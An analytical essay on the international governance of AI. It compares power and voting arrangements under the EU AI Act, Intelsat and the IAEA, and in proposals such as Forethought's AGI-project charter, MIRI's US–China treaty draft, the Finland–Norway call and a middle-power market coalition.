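### Does imposition concentrate power in the regulator?

On paper, the EU's arrangement concentrates power in the Commission. The Commission investigates developers, judges the evidence and sets the fine, working through the AI Office, which is one of its departments. It also appoints the scientific panel and the advisory forum. Before the Omnibus, the AI Office and the Board assessed codes of practice together. Now the Commission alone decides whether a code is adequate, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. No company or government has a comparable share of the decisions in any of the voluntary bodies, except possibly in SAFA, depending on what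 its founders reserve for themselves.

But other institutions can stop the Commission, and none of the voluntary bodies faces outside checks as strong. A company can see most of the evidence against it and answer the preliminary findings. It can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the AI Office gains no money by imposing a large one. Parliament and the Council can also change the law, as they did in July 2026, though only after the Commission proposes an amendment.

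The Office is also weaker in practice than its powers suggest, and the greater risk at present may be that it uses them too little. It had about 125 staff in October 2026. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that nowhere near enough and also wants the Office to have operational independence. The Commission decides whether to fine OpenAI, but it is also trying to attract AI investment and avoid a trade war with Washington. In July 2026, after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

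### Do the governed and the absent get more say?

People in the EU clearly have more say over the AI Act than over an industry agreement. They elect the lawmakers, and some can also act against developers directly. A company that builds on someone else's model can file a complaint against the developer under Article 89, and developers' employees can report violations confidentially through a tool that the Commission set up, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has no obligation to answer complaints from outsiders.

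Their advantage was smaller in the drafting of the Code. Most of the thousand participants could comment but had nothing to bargain with, while a developer could withhold its signature. The more of the law's content lawmakers leave to a voluntary code, the more the outcome depends on who can refuse, as it does when companies found a body by agreement. But the Act sets a minimum, so dissatisfied participants could appeal to the text Parliament had adopted, as some did in the letter. Critics of a private standard have no such text to appeal to.

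People outside the EU have a more serious objection, because the Act shapes models that they use too and they never voted for anyone who wrote it. Foreign developers have no vote either, but they had some influence, since American companies filled nearly half the places at the developers' workshops. They also had the support of the US government. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code, as Euronews (2025) reported, and the Trump administration had already threatened tariffs over European fines on American technology companies.

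A user in Nairobi has neither kind of influence. If a developer makes one model safer for everyone to satisfy EU regulators, that user benefits without being consulted. The user gains nothing if the developer offers its safeguards only in Europe, and loses if it raises prices everywhere to pay for compliance. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the Code offers lessons for governments elsewhere, but they would be choosing whether to copy a finished text. A Kenyan official could influence GPAI's policy tools or a vote in WAICO more directly, though neither body can impose fines.

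Europeans are also sometimes affected by the decisions of a government they did not elect. After American export-control orders in 2026, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's model Mythos, and an EU official admitted that it could happen again. The AI Act entitles the Commission to test any general-purpose model on the EU market, but it gives the Commission no power over a foreign government that blocks a model's export.

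## Intelsat and the International Atomic Energy Agency over decades

The Partnership on AI is only ten years old, and most other AI bodies date from 2020 or later, so their histories are too short to show whether founders keep their privileges as a technology spreads. Intelsat and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have much longer histories. Intelsat ran the first global system of communications satellites from 1964 until it was privatised in 2001, and the IAEA has promoted and inspected civilian nuclear energy since 1957. The United States led the founding of both when few countries could match its technology, and people who design international bodies for AI often use one or the other as a model.

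### A majority with a floor

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. American officials negotiated with European governments, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had an interim agreement by August 1964. They chose not to negotiate through the UN, where they expected developing countries to demand one vote per country, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

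Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs that it paid. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives Comsat 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought gives 60.1% for Comsat, which is probably a slip.) Negotiators based the quotas on estimated international telephone traffic but also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American quota by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

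Comsat could pass ordinary decisions alone. On fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favor had to exceed Comsat's own by at least 12.5 points. For some decisions about the first global system, the required margin fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days.

At the start, the European members had 30.5% of the votes in total. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5%, exactly the lower margin. If Europe voted as a bloc and the other three allies did too, the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member's vote is decisive, would divide power like this:

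| Decision | Votes needed | United States (61) | Europe (30.5) | Canada, Australia and Japan (8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourteen major subjects | 73.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Some of these, after 60 days | 69.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Europe could delay a contract for the first satellites for 60 days, but after that the United States could approve it with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe then had no more power than those three together, though it had more than three times their combined votes. Approval after the delay required 8.5 points more than Comsat's vote, which matched the three countries' combined share. This was probably deliberate, because American negotiators had insisted on including them as a counterweight to Europe. The quorum was set at the same level, so Europe could not stop a meeting by staying away.

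Countries that joined later could receive quotas of up to 17% in total, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion. At that limit Comsat would still have 61 × 0.83 = 50.6% of the votes, enough to keep its majority and the American veto. Europe would fall to 25.3% and could lose its veto, because the newcomers' 17 points would more than cover the 12.5-point margin.

Comsat also managed the system. It prepared the yearly budgets, recommended which satellites to build and selected most of the contractors, though a committee of the members had to approve the largest contracts. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but unanimity is weak evidence of equal influence, as it is on the board of the International Monetary Fund.

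### Why the United States accepted less

European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Article IX of the interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the American government then had three months to call a conference. The permanent arrangements had to give every party a chance to help determine general policy. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* includes an American contribution on these arrangements from October 1967, more than a year before the report was due. The conference opened in February 1969.

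The renegotiation clause did not guarantee anyone a particular share of the votes, however, and the interim agreement stayed in force until a replacement took effect. Two-thirds of the member states, together holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, had to ratify the replacement. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could have kept its majority by refusing to ratify.

The United States did not refuse, partly because it had already won the decisions it cared about most, so control over later ones was worth less to it. The telephone company AT&T had favored medium-altitude satellites, which would mainly have served traffic between rich countries. American officials wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, so they preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat adopted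 geostationary satellites and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

All sides had also expected the American lead to shrink. During the first talks, the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. By the end of the decade, France and West Germany were developing their own communications satellite, Symphonie. The United States wanted a single global system, and it needed other governments to build or permit ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies. If it had insisted on keeping its majority of the votes, the organisation's best customers might have left.

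Japan and Australia proposed the compromise on which negotiators based the final text. The definitive agreement, Intelsat (1971), took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than the interim agreement had envisaged. It tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites and capped any one governor's share at 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors. It also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. This was formally the principal organ, but on general policy it could only make recommendations. The Board approved budgets and contracts and set the charges.

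A major decision on the Board normally needed two-thirds of the votes, but it could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they had. So even with 40% of the votes, the United States needed at least three other governors to join it in blocking a decision.

If the Board had 25 governors, with the American governor casting 40% of the votes and each of the others 2.5%, the United States could pass a decision with eleven other governors or block one with three. Its Banzhaf index would be 31%, somewhat less than its share of the votes. Under the interim agreement, its index was at least 50% on every kind of decision in the table.

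Small members could also gain a seat on the Board. A group of at least five from the same region could send a governor whatever their combined share, with a limit of five such groups. A large member could not protect its position by blocking amendments alone, because an amendment could take effect with the approval of two-thirds of the states if they held two-thirds of the investment, or of 85% of the states whatever they held.

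This comes close to the self-binding by a leading power that Ikenberry describes, since the United States accepted limits it could have refused. But it accepted them only after nine years of majority control, and Comsat went on managing the system until 1979. The 40% cap soon mattered less than the rule that votes be regularly recalculated according to use. As other countries used the satellites more, Comsat's share fell to between a fifth and a quarter by the time of privatisation.

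### How Intelsat ended

Intelsat's rules were fairer by the 1980s, but the single system was breaking up. Countries had begun to launch domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional organisations such as Eutelsat and Arabsat followed, and fiber-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. The definitive agreement had let members build separate satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, whose findings were only recommendations. The end of the Cold War also removed much of America's original reason for supplying satellite links to poorer countries.

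In 2000 the US Congress passed a law threatening to restrict Intelsat's new services in the American market unless it privatised on terms Congress considered fair to competitors. The United States no longer held close to a majority of Intelsat's votes, but Intelsat could hardly do without American customers. Its members transferred the satellites to a private company in July 2001.

A small intergovernmental organisation remained to supervise the company's promises to countries that depended on its service. It kept the assembly, in which each state had one vote, but no longer owned any satellites. Poorer countries had more to lose than most from this change, because Intelsat's rule against price discrimination had given them the same low prices that competition produced in rich countries.

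### Seats for the most advanced states

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Under his plan, states with nuclear material would contribute some of it to a common bank, which other countries could draw on for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union was initially reluctant, and in 1954 the United States announced that it would go ahead without the Soviets.

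Eight governments prepared the first draft of the International Atomic Energy Agency's charter, called its Statute: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. They included the West's main nuclear powers and its main uranium suppliers, among them Belgium, which obtained uranium from the Congo. No country from Asia, Latin America or the Soviet bloc took part. After other governments objected, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the talks in 1956. Eighty-one states debated the twelve governments' text at a conference in New York that autumn and approved it unanimously in October. The Statute took effect in July 1957.

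Each state has one vote in the General Conference, the IAEA's yearly meeting of all members. The Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions, and the Statute originally filled its 23 seats in several ways:

- The outgoing Board chose the five members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.
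- It also chose the most advanced member in each of the five regions that had no country among those five. This effectively gave India the South Asian seat.
- It gave two seats to uranium producers from a list of Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one to a supplier of technical assistance.
- The General Conference elected the other ten.

The Board thus chose 13 of the next Board's 23 members. Every governor had one vote, and most decisions needed a simple majority, so the 13 could have outvoted the 10 elected members. They were very unlikely to vote as a bloc, since they included both superpowers and India.

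India had helped revise the draft but fought parts of it at the conference, with some support from other developing countries and the Soviet bloc. Its delegate Homi Bhabha, a physicist who led India's nuclear program, objected that inspections would fall on countries that needed the agency's help, while states that already had nuclear weapons could avoid them. India particularly disliked a clause that gave the agency control over plutonium produced in reactors it assisted. France and Switzerland brokered a compromise that let a state keep the plutonium it needed for peaceful purposes, under continued inspection, and deposit only the excess with the agency. India also tried to exempt natural uranium from inspection, but failed.

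India therefore protected itself more successfully than it changed the basic inequality. India could be hard to replace in a world agency, and it did not need anyone's goodwill to keep its seat as long as it remained the most advanced state in its region. A government with neither uranium nor a nuclear program could speak at the conference, but the other governments could found the agency without it.

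### A Board that grew around its founders

The Statute's amendment rule gives no state a veto. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The Statute also required the members to consider a general review at their fifth yearly session. Unlike Intelsat's renegotiation clause, this did not commit them to writing a new charter, and they never wrote one. They have changed the Board three times:

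| In force | Seats the outgoing Board fills | Elected seats | Total | Share that the outgoing Board fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| 1989 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% |

Developing countries gained most of the elected seats added in 1963 and 1973. In 1957, the thirteen members chosen by the outgoing Board could have passed a decision by simple majority on their own if they all agreed. A simple majority of the whole Board is now 18, so they would also need the votes of five elected members.

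The 1973 amendment also raised the number of seats for the most advanced members worldwide from five to nine. This suited countries such as West Germany and Italy, which wanted a secure place on the Board before they accepted inspections under the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The number rose to ten in 1989, after China joined. Both times, members made room for rising powers by adding seats, which was much easier than asking a founder to leave. The United States, Russia (earlier the Soviet Union), Britain, France and Canada have all sat on the Board since 1957.

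Belgium and Portugal, which had helped write the first draft, lost their privilege. The Statute named them among the uranium producers that would share two seats, but the 1973 amendment abolished those seats. Reserving seats for named countries looked outdated once those countries mattered less. A rule that favors whichever states are "most advanced" can last much longer because the states it favors can change, and most of the original ones have stayed near the top.

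The Board also has to decide which countries are most advanced, so politics can influence the choice. In 1977 it gave Africa's seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, although South Africa had by far the larger nuclear program. Governments wanted to isolate the apartheid regime, and South Africa could not veto the decision. South Africa returned to the Board after apartheid ended.

A fourth amendment shows how governments that are content with the present Board can preserve it without a veto, by not ratifying a change. In 1999 the General Conference voted to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but by 2025 fewer than half the members had accepted the amendment. It also requires 90% of those voting to approve a list that assigns every member to a region, and disputes over where Israel belongs make that difficult.

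Besides their seats on the Board, the leading states kept an advantage in inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only of civilian facilities that they volunteer. India never joined the treaty and tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, yet it kept its seat because the Statute assigns such seats for technical skill, not restraint. Bhabha's complaint about unequal inspections proved largely right, though India itself did quite well under the rules.

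### An Intelsat for advanced AI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) drafts a charter, modeled on Intelsat, for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip production: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. They would also ban training AI with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission.

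The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or how to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

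How much power this gives the allies depends on two details that the proposal leaves unclear. If two-thirds means two-thirds of all the equity, the United States needs another 14.7 points. While only the founders have votes, it would need nearly all of the other founders' 15 points, and if those eight founders held equal shares, any one of them could block a major decision. But if the threshold counts only votes that members can cast, and only the founders have any, the American share becomes 52 out of 67, or 78%, and the United States could meet the threshold alone. Only the rule that six founders must agree would then protect the allies, and the draft treaty text in the proposal's appendix leaves out that rule.

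The proposal also has physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down its data centers. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of an encrypted model, and nobody could run it until two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures might protect the allies better than votes would, because a government that has seized a working model has little reason to care about losing a vote.

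The arrangement would be temporary, like Intelsat's. A permanent one would have to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In the satellite talks, renegotiation helped the weaker parties because their alternatives had improved. Suppose a joint project is worth 100, and the leader and its allies split equally whatever it adds to what they could get alone. If the leader could get 60 alone and the allies 20, they would receive 70 and 30. If each side could later get 40 alone, each would receive 50. But if AGI let the leader get 85 alone and left the allies with 5, a new bargain would give the allies only 10. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to give up influence if its dominance grew.

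Allies have some leverage that Europe lacked in 1964. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. This could give the Dutch and Taiwanese governments a real say if they bargained before the United States found other suppliers. Yet Taiwan would not be a founder, despite TSMC's importance, because excluding it might make China more likely to join.

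Most countries would be in an even weaker position. A state that kept training frontier models without permission would lose AI-related trade with the members, so it might join mainly to keep that trade. According to the proposal, having so few founders would be unjust to most of the world's population but might be the only feasible way to keep AGI out of one country's hands. This argument is serious if the alternative is a purely American project, but much weaker if several companies would otherwise develop AGI under public supervision.

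Another difference from the satellite era is that private companies own most advanced AI models and chips, whereas the American government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets. A government can sign a treaty more quickly than it can take over a laboratory's staff, and the companies that won the contracts might have as much influence as Comsat had as Intelsat's manager.

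### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has proposed a different arrangement. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council. Each member would have a veto, so at first only these two countries would hold one. The Council could add states with significant power or leverage over AI, but either founder could block an addition.

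With two members, the veto gives each half the voting power. This makes the treaty more acceptable to both governments, since neither would let the other decide how fast it may develop AI. But each additional veto would make it harder to act. If each member independently had an even chance of supporting a proposal, a council of two would pass one in four proposals, and a council of five only one in 32. The draft is meant to keep the number of parties needed for a change small so that the treaty can adapt quickly. That is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it gives every excluded state a weaker position than it would have in the IAEA.

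The effect of a veto depends on what happens if nobody acts. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. No member could raise these limits alone, so in that case the veto favors caution. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubled every year despite the treaty's restrictions on research, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve what once took eight times as much computing. The limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level to stay equally strict, and either founder could veto the reduction.

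The treaty would bind its two leaders, the United States and China, more tightly than nuclear inspections bind the nuclear powers, because both would have to let others verify what they did with their own chips. The two governments would found the coalition voluntarily, but all other states would have less choice, and for many of them membership would be close to imposed. The coalition would invite every state to join and offer security and access to AI for permitted uses. It would sanction states that refused and, as a last resort, disrupt their AI development.

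Starting with the United States and China makes sense. By the draft's estimate, an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. A treaty that gave every state an equal vote but left out these two would stop very little AI development.

The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker in other respects. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and a bomb needs a substantial amount of one or the other. Advanced chips are also physical and scarce, so the draft would require monitored facilities for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. But a better training method can be an idea in somebody's head, and anyone who steals a model can copy it. The draft therefore also restricts research,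 and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Scientists would be subject to these rules without any say in the Council, and a government could misuse the power to question them.

### A call without the leading powers

The President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched a much looser proposal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating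 an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests inspectors with real authority, which the UN's scientific panel does not have. But according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call is not binding and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds and any testing regime. It also leaves open who would sit on the board and who would pay.

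In 1953 the country with the most advanced nuclear technology proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency and offered to share nuclear material. In 2026, by contrast, the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch, and no signatory had AI companies as advanced as the leading American and Chinese ones. The signatories can offer an AI agency legitimacy, money and access to their markets, but they cannot open the most important laboratories to inspectors. They would probably have to offer reserved seats or vetoes to bring in the United States and China, and might then end up with less power in the agency than the states that stayed away at the launch.

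The founders of an AI oversight body could follow the IAEA and reserve seats for the countries "most advanced" in AI, plus the most advanced in each region. Kenya or South Africa might then get a lasting seat for Africa, as India did for South Asia. A government with few AI researchers would have to win an election for one of the other seats. The IAEA's history suggests that such countries could gain more seats over time but might wait sixteen years for the biggest increase.

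Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects mainly that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather have the EU and the American government enforce existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The nuclear precedent supports him on timing. More than three and a half years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the start of the IAEA, and inspections became widespread only after 1970. But enforcement by the EU and the United States would leave other countries dependent on foreign regulators, as they are now.

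France endorsed part of the agenda seven weeks later. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated November, cites the September call and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository for material such as test results. Five of the six governments that signed in Paris had also joined the September call at its launch.

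The Paris declaration, however, proposes no new agency and leaves national authorities in charge of safety standards. It relies on the existing network of AI testing institutes to make methods and results easier to compare. This is more achievable than an IAEA for AI, and it would help small countries that cannot run their own tests. But it would not give their inspectors access to a model if the developer or its government wanted to withhold it.

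### Access to markets as a bargaining tool

Middle powers may have more influence over AI companies' sales than over their laboratories. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety rules. The rules would include testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also pool money for safety research and testing facilities, and report incidents to one another. LaForge and Orr suggest preparing a common agenda for the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

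In 2000, the United States no longer had the votes to impose a decision on Intelsat, but it still changed the organisation by threatening to limit its access to American customers. It could do this alone because its market was so large. Most middle powers would have to act together to apply the same pressure.

Suppose a developer makes $200 million a year in profit from each of ten countries, and following the coalition's rules would cost it $1.1 billion a year, mostly through later releases. A country that imposed the rules alone would lose access to the model, since the developer would rather give up $200 million than $1.1 billion. If all ten imposed them, leaving would lose the developer $2 billion, so it would comply. The coalition could survive the departure of four members but not five, because the remaining five markets would be worth only $1 billion.

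If the developer made its model safer for everyone, a country outside the coalition would benefit too, so each member would have some reason to let the others take the risk. The developer could also offer early access or a new data center to a government that was thinking of leaving. A coalition that included the whole EU would be harder to break up, because the EU regulates AI as a single market, under a law that individual members cannot opt out of.

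Dependence on these models also gives their developers power. A hospital or ministry that relies on an American model cannot replace it quickly, so its government may give in before the developer does. The American government could retaliate with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over European fines, or restrict model exports. Downloadable Chinese models would make such restrictions less painful, but a government would struggle to keep those models out of its market if their developers ignored its rules.

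The plan would give the most power to governments with large markets, especially the EU and India, and comparatively little to small states. The governments would negotiate the rules with one another and then impose them on developers. The coalition does not exist yet. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the September call by late October, but of the five countries outside the EU that PYMNTS names as possible members, only South Africa had signed at the call's launch.
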